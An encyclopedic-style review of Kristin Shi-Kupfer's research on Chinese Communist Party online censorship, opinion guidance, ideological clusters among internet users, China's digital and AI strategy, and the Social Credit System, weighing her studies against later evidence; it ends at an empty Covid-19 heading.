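# Kristin Shi-Kupfer's research on digital China and online control

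## Shi-Kupfer's career and the system of online control she studies

Kristin Shi-Kupfer is a German China scholar and former Beijing correspondent who studies how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) tries to govern what people read and write online. She is professor of sinology at the University of Trier. From 2013 to 2020 she headed research on politics, society and media at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank, where she remains a Senior Associate Fellow. Most of her larger studies have co-authors. They draw on party documents, Chinese social media posts and interviews, which few European readers can access themselves. Some of this material could no longer be collected. Shi-Kupfer, Ohlberg and colleagues (2017) reported in *Ideas and Ideologies Competing for China's Political Future* that tighter controls had already made a study like theirs impossible.

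### Career and institutional home

She studied sinology and political science between 1994 and 2001 at Trier, at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Henan University, according to the University of Trier's *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer* page. From 2007 to 2011 she reported from Beijing for German-language media, including the Austrian magazine Profil and the Protestant news agency epd. She completed her doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum in 2009, on the spiritual and religious groups that emerged in China after 1978, when the party began its market reforms. Religion and human rights are still among her research interests.

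Her profile at the think tank MERICS, *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, also lists an earlier research post at the University of Freiburg and gives September 2020 as the end of her MERICS job. Her research area there, Public Policy and Society, was broad. For instance, she and George G. Chen wrote an essay on judicial reform for Heilmann and Stepan's *China's Core Executive* (2016), a MERICS collection on Xi Jinping's leadership. Since 2019 she has sat on a Sino-German working group on digital business models, which two German federal ministries initiated. At Trier she has followed Chinese public debates in a joint project with MERICS.

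MERICS belongs to Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen that the Schmidt family endowed. According to MERICS's *Advisory Board* page, the foundation was the institute's only funder from 2013 to 2018, which includes the year the 2017 study appeared, although the European Research Council paid for parts of that research. In 2024 the foundation supplied 52.6 percent of a budget of just under 4 million euros, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page, down from the 66 percent that MERICS gave for 2023. The institute's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists about 2.14 million euros from the foundation in 2025, 470,000 from the German foreign ministry, and smaller sums from the German research ministry, the European Commission and the British Foreign Office, the last partly for a confidential project.

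MERICS forbids agreements that fix research results in advance and takes no money from actors it considers anti-democratic. It also states in the register that it wants to help develop policy options in line with European interests and values, so its recommendations come from a declared standpoint. Its account of the party's rules depends less on that standpoint, because it rests largely on party documents that others can check.

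### Why the party polices ideas

That account takes up the second chapter of the 2017 study, which Shi-Kupfer wrote with Mareike Ohlberg, Simon Lang and Bertram Lang. They begin with the party's fear of losing power. In December 2012 Xi Jinping, newly in charge of the party, said that corruption, disloyalty in the military and a failure to maintain ideological unity had brought down the Soviet Union. The party had already admitted in a 2004 resolution, after the "colour revolutions" toppled several governments, that it could lose power through a crisis of legitimacy. The Arab Spring of 2010 and 2011 renewed that fear.

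The leadership also wants a justification for its rule that will still hold when rapid growth ends. Nationalism is the obvious substitute but a risky one, because nationalists can turn on a government that looks soft. In the 1990s and 2000s, the party struggled to calm protests against the United States and Japan. So it asks people to believe in the system itself, which it calls the China Path and presents as a Chinese model of development and an alternative to liberal democracy. The financial crisis of 2008 made that alternative easier to promote.

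Sebastian Heilmann, president of MERICS when the 2017 study came out, emphasizes the party's own decay in his introduction to the collection he edited with Stepan. He argues that by 2012 corruption and informal deals between officials and businesspeople had undermined the chain of command. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since Shi-Kupfer and her co-authors rank party members and officials as the most important audience for propaganda. Both accounts of the leadership's motives, though, rest mostly on what it says and does. A speech to officials about the Soviet collapse is also a convenient way to demand obedience, so the evidence for real fear is weaker than the evidence for the policy.

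### Document No. 9

On April 22, 2013 the General Office of the CCP's Central Committee issued an internal notice on the state of the "ideological sphere", better known as Document No. 9. An English translation, DigiChina's *Communiqué on the Current State of the Ideological Sphere (Document No. 9)* (2013), gives the seven currents of thought that officials were to oppose:

1. Western constitutional democracy, including the separation of powers, multi-party politics, independent courts and an army that answers to the state instead of the party.
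2. "Universal values", the claim that freedom, democracy and human rights hold for everyone.
3. Civil society, meaning the theory that individual rights come first in social life and the state may not interfere with them.
4. Neoliberalism, in the sense of complete privatisation and markets without state intervention.
5. Western ideas of journalism, such as the press as a "fourth estate" or the free flow of information online.
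6. "Historical nihilism", the party's term for retelling its history as a string of mistakes.
7. Doubts about the reforms since 1978, or about whether China is still socialist.

Most of the list targets Western ideas, but the last two items also apply to critics from the left. The General Office objects both to people who think market reform has gone too far and to those who want more of it. It also objects to anyone who uses either the Mao era or the decades after 1978 to discredit the other.

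The notice bars party members from spreading views that contradict the party's line, and it orders officials to deny "mistaken" ideas any channel and to strengthen the guidance of opinion online. It is not a law and sets no penalties. Mingjing, a Chinese-language magazine in the United States, printed the full text in September 2013. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) expresses confidence that the text is authentic but leaves open whether it came from the central leadership or from one faction. Later policy has made the factional reading hard to sustain, and ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) treats the notice as an early sign of how Xi would govern.

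The state treated the leak as a crime. The Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* reports that the journalist Gao Yu confessed on television to passing a secret document to a foreign website, and that her lawyer all but acknowledged it was this one. A televised confession is poor evidence of who leaked the document, but it shows how seriously the authorities took the leak.

### Who answers for a lapse

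The party makes individuals responsible for applying these broad prohibitions. The formula in Document No. 9 is "who is in charge, is responsible". Shi-Kupfer and colleagues explain that editors and journalists answer personally for what they publish and can lose money or their jobs over it. Some got into trouble for reprinting a photo without noticing an English reference on it to Tiananmen, the Beijing square at the centre of the 1989 protests. Others had copied a foreign news agency's item without removing the word "country" for Taiwan. The study cites bulletins from 2000 for these cases, so the method long predates Xi's rule.

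Its reach has grown, however. A 2015 party document set up a responsibility system for ideological work in party committees, and committees at all levels, including those at universities, have since decided who answers for mistakes. Supervisors there are also liable for what their subordinates say. Universities were already under pressure. DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Further Strengthening and Improving Propaganda and Ideology Work* (2015) concerns a directive from that January, one of a series meant to impose stricter political discipline on academics. The responsibility system was still in use seven years after the MERICS study. In *新时代高校意识形态工作责任制落实的路径研究*, an article from a vocational college in Jiangsu province, 周 (2024) discussed how universities should divide the responsibility and supervise the work.

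Shi-Kupfer and her co-authors consider this a very effective way of controlling what people publish and teach. They support this judgment with examples rather than measurements, and self-censorship is hard to measure. But an editor who can lose a job over a caption, and who does not know exactly where the limit is, has a clear incentive to cut more than the rules require.

### Three classes of dispute

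The party treats only some disagreement as hostile. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues use the same 2015 document to describe three classes of dispute, each with its own official response. They don't give examples for the classes. The cases in the last column come from elsewhere in their study and fit the classes reasonably well.

| Class | How the party sees the statement | Official response | A case that fits |
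|---|---|---|---|
| Academic question: the party has not defined a right answer | Exploration without malice | Open discussion between equals | In May 2016 economists argued online over supply-side reform and stimulus |
| Misunderstanding: the party has a clear position | A misguided opinion, also without malice | Persuasion with "logic and reasonable arguments" | In July 2016 state media told people boycotting the American restaurant chain KFC that patriotism must be rational |
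| Political issue: the party accepts only one position | A hostile, planned provocation | Refute and combat it | In February 2016 the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang attacked Xi's demand that party media serve the party; censors deleted his posts and his whole account on Weibo, a microblogging platform similar to Twitter |

The scheme helps to explain why one critic gets a lecture and another loses his account, but it is much less useful for predicting which will happen. The topic does not determine the class. Economics counted for years as a fairly open subject, yet neoliberalism is on the 2013 list, and the authorities tightened controls on economic journalists from early 2015. Shi-Kupfer and her co-authors infer the class from the penalty. If a small offence brings a harsh punishment, they write, officials must have judged the underlying problem to be political. That may well be right, but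 no outcome could count against it. Their claim that the class of political problems has expanded under Xi is firmer.

### Opinion guidance

Besides deleting content, the system uses opinion guidance, which means steering debate by adding, promoting or rewarding approved messages. A single order often requires both. China Digital Times (2015) published a leaked instruction, dated February 9, 2015, for media to spread the main points of essays by the education minister, Yuan Guiren, and a second author, and not to print or repost criticism of them. The website withheld the name of the issuing body to protect its source, so outsiders cannot easily check the text. The Central Propaganda Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, share responsibility for deletion and guidance. The regulator serves as the office of a leadership group that Xi heads.

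Much of the guidance comes from official accounts. By the end of 2014, government bodies and officials ran more than 100,000 accounts on the messaging service WeChat and 180,000 on Weibo. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues took these figures from a 2016 MERICS paper that she had written with Hauke Gierow and Karsten Luc. The figures are more than a decade old and don't show how many people read the accounts.

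Party language had long been stiff, but propaganda officials also began to hire public relations firms, some of them foreign, to make cartoons and short videos. *How leaders are made* (2013) contrasts American elections, which money distorts, with the careful training of Chinese leaders. *Who is Xi Dada?*, which the party newspaper People's Daily produced in 2015, presents Xi as a man who looks after China as he would his own family. Older methods, such as nationwide study campaigns and the selection of "model citizens", continued.

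Online commentators are also part of the system. Chinese internet users call the paid ones the "Fifty Cent Army", after the fee they supposedly earn per post, and the unpaid ones the "Volunteer Army". The two are difficult to tell apart from outside, and the 2017 study, which sorted users by their political ideas, groups both as "Party Warriors". Prominent universities were training commentators as early as 2005, and online job advertisements for the work do not ask for party membership. In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Youth League each started a campaign to recruit helpers to post "positive" messages and criticise "negative" ones. They are rewarded partly with visibility, since censors rarely interfere with their posts and platforms display them prominently.

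### Censorship as protectionism

Shi-Kupfer and colleagues explain the party's pairing of promotion and deletion by comparing it to trade policy. A government that wants its own "national champions" may keep foreign firms out until domestic ones can compete with them. The researchers argue that the party does the same with ideas. It sees itself as the weaker side in a contest with the West over who gets heard, so it shuts out rival ideas while its own develop. The comparison helps explain why the party was closing down debate in the same years in which it paid for new videos and planned 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks.

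The comparison with trade protection fits less well in two places. Some of the banned ideas are domestic, most notably the left-wing attack on market reform. Protection of this kind is also supposed to be temporary, and the study cites a 2016 commentary in the nationalist newspaper Global Times that described the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, as a measure that would last only until China and the West were equally influential. A decade later, there is little sign of it being lifted. In *Ideological Indoctrination under Xi Jinping*, the political scientist Minxin Pei describes the most sustained indoctrination programme since Mao. He takes the party's reliance on coercion and material incentives as a sign of how hard the task is, which is roughly what a critic of tariffs would expect of a sheltered industry.

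The rules have become more formal. In autumn 2025 the Central Committee issued Regulations on Ideological and Political Work, with 14 chapters and 58 articles. In the study notes *《中国共产党思想政治工作条例》学习笔记*, 施 (2025) compares the regulations with earlier "opinions" on the same subject, a looser kind of party document. By spring 2026 a college in Henan province had put the regulations on its weekly timetable. Its programme for the ninth week of term, *2025-2026 学年第二学期第九周政治理论学习* (2026), combines the Propaganda Department's explanation of the regulations with a handbook on misconduct by teachers and two on national security.

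## The 2017 study of political disagreement on the Chinese internet

Regulations and study sessions show only what the party wants people to think, so Shi-Kupfer and colleagues studied what internet users did think. They ran a survey in the summer of 2016, sorted political opinion into eleven groups and analysed several hundred posts from four online controversies. They concluded that the party had built the "hardware" for ideological control without winning broad agreement. They have good evidence that people disagreed in public, but much weaker evidence of how many did.

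### The survey

Chinese internet users like to label each other's politics with terms such as "Mao fan" or "US fan". The researchers collected common labels from social media and tested them on 100 people from their own networks, including teachers, doctors and entrepreneurs, to see whether they were widely understood. A Chinese polling company then recruited about 1,550 urban internet users from all of China except Xinjiang and Tibet. The political scientist Daniela Stockmann helped draft and organise this main survey. Its sample resembled China's internet population in age, gender, region and education, but nearly half of the country was still offline in 2016.

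Direct political questions are risky in China, so the questionnaire avoided some of them. For instance, it asked people which values they considered mainstream in society, not which values they held themselves. "Freedom" and "democracy" came up often, and the researchers' chart heading said that respondents "value" both. This overstates the result, since someone who wrote "democracy" may simply have remembered it from the party's list of "core socialist values", which appears on posters across China and also includes freedom, equality and patriotism.

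The multiple-choice questions gave clearer results:

| Question | Main result |
|---|---|
| Do national interests rank above individual ones? | 62% agreed |
| Is China's national influence too small? | 62% agreed |
| Is the spread of Western values good or bad? | 75% said good |
| Does the market economy have too much or too little influence? | 74% said too much |
| Is there too much or too little personal freedom? | 54% said too little |

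The repeated 62 percent is probably a coincidence rather than a mistake, because the two totals break down differently. On national interests, 53 percent agreed somewhat and 9 percent strongly, while on China's influence, 57 percent agreed somewhat and 5 percent strongly. The researchers report the second result as support for a China that is "more assertive internationally", but the question was about influence, and a person can want a more influential China without wanting a more aggressive one.

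The market result has a different weakness. The 915 answers on one side and 329 on the other leave out about 300 people, or a fifth of the sample. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have preferred not to give one.

The most striking figure is the 75 percent for Western values, which contradicts the party line. In their summary of the study, Shi-Kupfer and colleagues report that 92 percent of respondents viewed Europe favourably and 78 percent the United States. But the same respondents described "US fans" as people who worship foreign countries and love the dollar. Support for democracy also fell in another series of surveys, the Asian Barometer, where the share of Chinese respondents who called democracy always preferable to other kinds of government dropped from 72 percent in 2002 to 41.5 percent in 2014 to 2016. The researchers suspect that fear explains part of this decline,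 and they concede that it would take a new project to find out what people mean by a word like "freedom". The same applies to "Western values", which could mean anything from competitive elections to consumer choice.

### Eleven clusters on two axes

The researchers define ideological clusters as groups of people who share political ideas but have no organisation and mostly don't know each other offline. They mapped the clusters on two axes, one running from universal values to nationalism and the other from a paternalistic, repressive state to a pluralistic, laissez-faire one.

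Party Warriors, who take the party's side online, are closest to the official line. They treat love of the country and love of the party as the same thing. Survey respondents who sympathised with them tended to be party members and were more likely than others to be unhappy with their own finances. Flag Wavers are more aggressive nationalists, who once flooded the Facebook page of Taiwan's then newly elected president, Tsai Ing-wen, with slogans. Their sympathisers had travelled abroad more than average.

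Mao Lovers miss the equality of the planned economy, and many are current or former employees of state firms in medium-sized cities. The party can neither disown them nor do what they want. In January 2016, local authorities in Henan demolished a giant statue of Mao that businesses and residents had paid about three million yuan to build. Industrialists judge political systems by their results, above all in technology, and readily criticise the government for wasteful spending. Some consider democracy outdated, while others think it gives entrepreneurs more freedom. Democratizers want a free press, independent courts and competitive elections, and many lived through the protests of 1989. By 2016, many followers of the liberal clusters had scaled back their hopes to democratic reform within the party.

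The other six are China Advocates, Traditionalists, Equality Advocates, Market Lovers, Humanists and US Lovers.

The survey covered only five of the eleven clusters on this map, because it included just six labels and two of them, one neutral and one hostile, referred to US Lovers. The other six clusters came from interviews with a review panel of 16 prominent representatives of the various camps, whom the researchers found through recommendations and names given by respondents. The panel's judgement also largely determined where each cluster sits. The map therefore shows the debate as its well-known participants see it, and the sizes of the clusters are estimates of their visibility.

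Pan and Xu mapped political disagreement differently in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, which analysed 460,532 responses to a 50-question online quiz, collected between 2012 and 2014. Participants chose to take part, so they do not represent the population either. Pan and Xu found three dimensions: political institutions, the economy combined with social values, and nationalism. People who favour democratic institutions also tend to favour markets and to be less nationalistic, and they are on average richer and better educated. But the strongest pattern explained only about 18 percent of the variation in the answers. Because opinions are so loosely related, it is hard to sort people into distinct camps, and the eleven clusters may be better understood as labels for arguments than as groups of people. The two studies are also not fully independent, because the MERICS map adapts an earlier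 version of Pan and Xu's work.

Mulvad (2018), in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, an article with the same main title, objects to using nationalism as an axis. Drawing on interviews with 28 leading intellectuals, he argues that worry about the nation motivates nearly all of them, including liberals, so nationalism does little to distinguish their positions. He replaces it with an axis from socialism to capitalism and adds a second from elite rule to self-government by the people as equals. His map includes positions for socialists who want democracy and for Confucians who want free markets but not democracy. The MERICS data give his argument some support, since even among posts by Democratizers, only a third expressed a negative view of China.

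The MERICS researchers call their clusters "durable", which a single survey cannot establish, but later work supports them. In *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, Pan and Xu (2025) questioned 891 urban adults in early 2019 and reached 55 percent of them again a month later. The two sets of answers on politics, the market, nationalism and tradition correlated at about 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match), which is comparable to results from the United States. Pan and Xu also found fairly stable views among Chinese students questioned a year apart.

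### Four debates and 320 posts

To see how the clusters argue, the researchers chose four controversies from 2015 and 2016. For each, they took the 20 most influential posts from each of four platforms: Weibo, the large general forum Tianya, the liberal-leaning Maoyan and the nationalist Tiexue. They coded these 320 posts by author, ideological leaning, and attitude to the party, China and the West. They also drew on two smaller sites, Guancha and Gongshiwang.

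The foreign policy debate began on July 12, 2016, when an arbitration tribunal in The Hague rejected China's claim to historic rights in the South China Sea. The Philippines had brought the case, but many people in China suspected the United States of being behind it. Protesters gathered outside KFC branches in several cities and called online for a national boycott. Their appeals spread to all the forums in the study but found broader support only on Tiexue.

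Most people who wrote prominent posts thought the boycotters were harming China. Some people mocked them for organising an anti-American protest on iPhones. Others wanted the violent ones jailed, or compared them to the Boxers, the anti-foreign movement of around 1900. One blogger used the stock party propaganda phrases "Western enemy forces" and national rejuvenation, but blamed the boycotters for holding that rejuvenation back. Liberal users were angrier with the police, believing that officers had tolerated a protest they would have stopped if liberals had organised it. In a few posts, users called Russia the proper target because it had taken far more Chinese territory.

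The party's own outlets contradicted one another. On Weibo, the Communist Youth League claimed that "US-loving intellectuals" had posed as boycotters to make honest patriots look bad, and Party Warriors took up the theory. Hu Xijin, the editor of Global Times, said he had bought KFC that day because it had nothing to do with patriotism. Days after the League's post, People's Daily and the state news agency Xinhua warned against breaking the law and called for "rational" patriotism, and the debate then faded.

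Shi-Kupfer and her co-authors take this sequence as evidence that ordinary users can set the agenda. State media reacted to a dispute they had not started. But people were also protesting outside restaurants, which may have worried the leadership more than anything on Tianya. Researchers can't tell from online posts alone whether the online debate or the protests prompted the reaction.

The other three debates followed different lines:

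- In January 2015 the education minister, Yuan Guiren, called for keeping "Western values" out of teaching. Professors replied that Marxism and the modern university also came from the West, and even nationalists who liked the idea accused him of empty talk.
- The media debate of February 2016 followed Ren Zhiqiang's attack on Xi's demand for loyal media. State media tried to turn the affair into a question of one party member's discipline, but users argued about the role of the press in general.
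- In May 2016 People's Daily printed an interview with an anonymous "authoritative person" who attacked growth through credit. Free-market and Maoist commentators both used the opening to criticise the government's economic policy, from opposite sides.

Official voices and Party Warriors together wrote just over a third of the posts. Their share was 56 percent in the media debate, which raised the average considerably, and between about 19 and 29 percent in the other three. Across all four debates, 28 percent of posts were negative about the party's line, but only 10 percent were negative about the Chinese nation. Attitudes to the two were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.22, so many people evidently love the country without accepting the party's view of what that requires.

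Western countries or Western influence came up in 42 percent of posts, and about 60 percent of those used the term "Western" negatively or denounced developments abroad. That share is roughly a quarter of all posts, which fits the researchers' conclusion that anti-Western feeling did not dominate. However, only 14 percent of the posts that mentioned the West, or about 6 percent of the total, used the term positively, so negative posts outnumbered positive ones by about four to one. The researchers warn that these figures understate liberal opinion, because people who defend universal values often don't call them Western, and many objections to anti-Western posts appeared in the comment sections.

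### From posts to opinions

All 320 posts had survived censorship, so for the education debate the researchers also searched Weiboscope, an archive of deleted Weibo posts, using the same keywords and period. Most of the popular deleted posts had defied Yuan and other party members who denounced Western values. Some alleged that his family profited from the new, ideologically purified textbooks. Several drew on the party's own history, quoting Deng Xiaoping's policy of reform and opening against the anti-Western campaign. None of the surviving posts made that kind of argument.

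This is the study's best evidence about what its data leave out, but it covers only one debate on one platform. Weiboscope is also incomplete, so nobody can use it to calculate how much criticism disappeared.

Censorship and paid commentary both make Chinese internet users look more loyal than they are. The disagreement that remains visible is therefore a minimum, so the study's finding of diversity is fairly safe. However, several of the researchers' choices tend to overstate disagreement. They picked the four cases because people were arguing about them, and chose posts partly for how intensely people debated them. They also took as many posts from Maoyan, the best-known forum for liberal views, as from Tianya, although Maoyan had 1.1 million users and Tianya had 120 million registered users. About half the posts quoted in the study come from Maoyan.

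Shi-Kupfer and her co-authors acknowledge much of this. They call their results an approximation, and say that the four cases are not representative and that they could not clearly assign about a third of the posts to a cluster. Their conclusions are sometimes less careful. For example, they write that people in a majority of the clusters reject equating the country with the party. But they defined the eleven clusters themselves, and the people in most of those clusters could still be a minority overall.

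The survey has its own distortion, since respondents may give the answer that seems safe. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) measures this effect. Around 90 percent of Chinese respondents say they support the party when asked directly, but support falls to 50–70 percent in a list experiment, where people state only how many items on a list they agree with, not which ones. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, also considers stated support for the regime exaggerated.

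Fear of this kind cannot easily explain why 75 percent approved of Western values, because that was the less safe answer, but it could well have inflated the 62 percent who put the nation first. People who hide their opposition to the regime are also not necessarily liberals. *Oppose Autocracy without Support for Democracy* found in a national online survey that 40 percent of those who said they opposed the current regime also resisted adopting democracy. Similarly, the MERICS researchers found that critics in the four debates opposed the official line from several different positions and never united.

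### The red flags since 2017

The researchers end the study by forecasting how the party would exert control. They expected it to continue with subtle pressure in stable times, helped by the Social Credit System, but thought a severe economic and political crisis could push it towards open coercion. They also listed ten "red flags" that would indicate a move to complete ideological control. The list is difficult to score because they set no thresholds, but some of the flags are concrete enough to check.

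The clearest case is the cult around the leader. In October 2017, the month the study appeared, the party wrote "Xi Jinping Thought" into its constitution, and since 2021 pupils have studied it from primary school. Another flag was regulation that demands conformity from people outside the party. The Patriotic Education Law, in force since January 2024, goes a long way in this direction by imposing duties on schools, families and internet companies. Regular compulsory study sessions "for every citizen", a separate flag, have not been introduced. It is still mostly party members, students and public employees who have to attend such sessions.

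So far, the researchers have been wrong to expect forced mergers between private technology companies and state telecom firms. Instead, the state has taken small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes cost far less than mergers and give the state a say in how the businesses operate.

The closure of political forums is harder to judge. Gongshiwang, which leaned liberal but published several camps, had gone offline in October 2016, so this warning sign had already partly appeared when the researchers listed it. Tianya went offline in April 2023, after its operator ran out of money and fell behind on its server bills. Its users had been leaving for mobile apps for years. Tianya closed because of financial trouble rather than a ban, but the effect on long political arguments is much the same. Guancha, which reportedly has official support,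 has kept publishing.

At least two of the six sites have gone offline, so researchers cannot simply repeat the analysis of posts. Access to other material has also worsened. Brussee and von Carnap (2024) report in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* that the authorities now require commercial data providers to restrict foreign users. Surveys remained possible for longer. Pan and Xu could still survey people in China in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but they left out politically sensitive questions and current events.

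## The 2019 study of digital technology, AI and social control

In *China's Digital Rise*, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg (2019) look at networks, data and artificial intelligence (AI), and at what Europe should do about them. The study grew out of a foresight paper that the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, commissioned in autumn 2018. The MERICS researchers Yishu Mao, Anna Holzmann and Helena Legarda drafted parts of it.

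Unlike the 2017 study, the 2019 study relies mostly on Chinese plans and laws, industry reports and press articles, plus a workshop with experts from government, business and think tanks. These sources are good evidence of what the leadership wanted, but weaker evidence of what officials and companies then did.

### One strategy with three aims

The 2019 study mainly argues that the party uses a single digital strategy to pursue growth, control at home and power abroad. The party's legitimacy depends heavily on economic performance, so it needs high-tech industries to replace cheap manufacturing. It also wants to use the same technology to enforce laws and monitor companies and citizens. Abroad, it wants Chinese firms to build networks and Chinese representatives to shape technical standards.

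"Smart cities" show how one product can serve all three aims. They use cloud computing and connected sensors for tasks such as traffic control, waste collection and policing. Citing the consulting firm Deloitte, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg write that China had about 500 such projects in 2018, half the world's total. These projects improve public services but also give the authorities more cameras and data. Outside China, the telecommunications company Huawei signed a smart-city agreement with Duisburg and began installing video surveillance in Belgrade.

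The word "strategy" suggests more unity than there was. The study describes a dispute in which state-owned firms and planning officials preferred self-reliance, while newer industries wanted foreign capital and know-how. *Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021) describes a related problem, that more than 20 cities have drawn up their own AI policies. Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, warns of duplicated effort and waste.

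The party-state steers private technology firms with favours as well as orders. It blocked foreign competitors of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and let the three raise money on foreign stock markets. Huawei and ZTE benefited from state funding and preferential procurement. The party also sets up committees inside companies and gives entrepreneurs seats in political institutions, while regulators can delay or relax the rules. The government also buys "special management shares" of 1 to 2 percent, an early form of the small stakes it now holds in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

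However, the dependence is mutual, because the state needs the companies' data and engineers. Officials involved in drafting the e-commerce law worried that Alibaba had its own customs arrangements and even security guards. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg cautiously call the party's means of controlling such firms "fairly effective".

### Data, censorship and the AI race

The third chapter covers control within China, starting with the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017. Under Article 31, almost any industry can count as "critical infrastructure" if damage to it, or a data leak, might seriously endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. Companies must store personal and other "important" data in China and carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. The internet regulator can inspect products used in critical infrastructure, including their source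 code. According to the chapter, the data rules borrow heavily from EU law but do little to limit what the Chinese government may do with data.

Censorship was also reaching into more private spaces. In September 2017 the regulator made people who run private chat groups liable for what members write, extending to ordinary users a personal responsibility that editors had long carried. In Xinjiang, the authorities were collecting huge amounts of data in the name of fighting terrorism, mainly to contain the Uyghur population. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg describe the region as a testing ground for AI, because developers can use surveillance footage to improve facial recognition.

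Their separate case study of AI is mostly about industrial competition. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, which convinced Chinese policymakers that they had to catch up. In July 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By 2018 China was filing 30,000 AI patents a year, 2.5 times as many as the United States. The case study warns that patent counts are a limited measure. China still depended on foreign chips and lacked skilled people, and some Chinese experts feared that government money was creating an "AI bubble".

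Two of the study's figures also need care. The authors compare a French research fund of 1.5 billion euros with 13.5 billion for the city of Tianjin alone, but the Tianjin money was announced, not necessarily spent. They also attribute a target of more than 150 billion dollars for the AI industry to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. This target probably comes from the 2017 AI plan, whose goal for 2030 Zeng gives as 1,000 billion yuan, roughly the same sum.

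### Advice to Europe

The study builds four scenarios from two questions: whether China acts cooperatively or assertively, and whether Europe is united or divided. A united Europe would secure fair terms from a cooperative China or face a confrontation with an assertive one. If Europe were divided, Chinese firms would push further into its market or, in the worst case, Europe would fall behind both China and the United States. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recommend that Europe build up its own digital industry, assess the security of 5G mobile networks jointly and attach conditions to market access for Chinese investors. They also recommend closing the gaps in export controls that let European firms help build China's surveillance state, and searching Chinese experts' online debates for weak points and disagreements.

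### The citizen score

The Social Credit System is a collection of national and local schemes that record the conduct of companies and people and reward or punish it. The government's main plan for it ran from 2014 to 2020, and many foreign journalists expected a single system with a score for every citizen by the end. MERICS researchers held a milder version of this view. In the 2017 study, Shi-Kupfer and her co-authors expected the system to rate citizens by trustworthiness and political loyalty. Another MERICS paper, by Ohlberg, Shazeda Ahmed and Bertram Lang, described it similarly. According to ChinaFile's summary of that paper, *Central Planning Local Experiments*, the system's purpose was to "monitor and rate" citizens and companies.

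By 2019 Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg were more careful. They counted more than 40 fragmented local pilots, along with commercial schemes such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit, and contradicted media reports that the system would be complete by 2020. Their table of existing measures lists no nationwide score for individuals, but they write that people "are to be assigned a score". These are compatible if the table describes the present and the text describes the plan. But they clearly expected the pieces to come together, and thought the result could be a powerful and comprehensive way to steer behaviour.

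Two years later, *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published by their own institute, MERICS, concluded that there would be no unified citizen score and that the original plan had never included one. The report drew on 1,456 national and provincial documents and about 1,000 from cities. The system mainly keeps files on whether companies and people obey the law.

For individuals it works mostly through blacklists. If a court finds, for example, that someone can repay a debt but refuses to, it puts the person on a public list, and other agencies then add their own penalties, such as restrictions on travel or on certain classes of hotel. Such debtors accounted for 70 to 90 percent of blacklistings in the 28 cities the government had chosen as models. Altogether these cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5 percent of their population.

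Some cities award points, but participation is voluntary, and MERICS compares the schemes to airline loyalty programmes. About 15 percent of residents had joined in Hangzhou, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu, and fewer used their accounts regularly. The central authorities have banned punishments for low scores. Some of the more ambitious plans never got far, including Suzhou's unrealised plan to work with gaming platforms to deduct points from video gamers.

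A system without a score can still be harsh and political. One company that had failed to pay about 600 yuan ended up on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on billions. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. The 2017 expectation about political loyalty was wrong about the method but not baseless, because the blacklists enforce all kinds of rules, including repressive ones.

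The newest official documents confirm that there is no national citizen score, although they don't rule out local ones. The *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025), issued jointly with the State Council's General Office, allows local authorities and departments to evaluate individuals as a reference for rewards, but strictly forbids them to include private information or anything unrelated to credit. Serious penalties remain, and people on the worst blacklists can lose access to government funds and civil-service jobs. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that citizens gained no better protection from state control. No dedicated national law backs the limits, either. One had been in preparation since at least 2020, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026.

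Companies have come much closer to a unified rating. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) requires government departments to grade them from A to D at least once a year. A company graded D overall cannot get an A in its industry evaluation. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to clear up company ratings that local authorities introduced without following national rules. Progress has been slow even here. When the 2025 guidelines came out, experts cited by the State Council still named fragmented rules and data silos as problems to solve.

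Measured against this record, the 2019 study did well on the state of the system and worse on its direction:

| What Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The system would not be complete by 2020 | The leadership was still trying to unify it in 2025 and 2026 | Right |
| Government agencies were reluctant to share data | By 2021, various sectoral databases shared only 10 to 25 percent of their blacklist records with the central ones | Right |
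| Individuals were to receive a score | Only voluntary local points schemes appeared | Wrong |
| A working system depended on data from private companies | The authorities kept the technology firms out of the official system, though some won contracts to build its data platforms | Wrong |
| Linked sub-systems could become a comprehensive instrument | Companies are getting unified grades, while the leadership has narrowed what officials may count for individuals | Partly right |

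The 2019 study's main mistake was to treat fragmentation as a temporary obstacle. It described what the system could do "once these conflicts are resolved", as if Beijing wanted everything tested in the pilots, but the central authorities stopped some of the experiments, partly because they feared a backlash.

The 2019 study also suggested that officials might combine social credit with data from surveillance projects such as those in Xinjiang. MERICS instead found a fairly clear division of labour, in which the police run separate and much more invasive systems, including camera networks with almost nationwide coverage. The study's short passage on Xinjiang has therefore proved a better guide to how the state watches people than its longer one on social credit.

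### Covid-19

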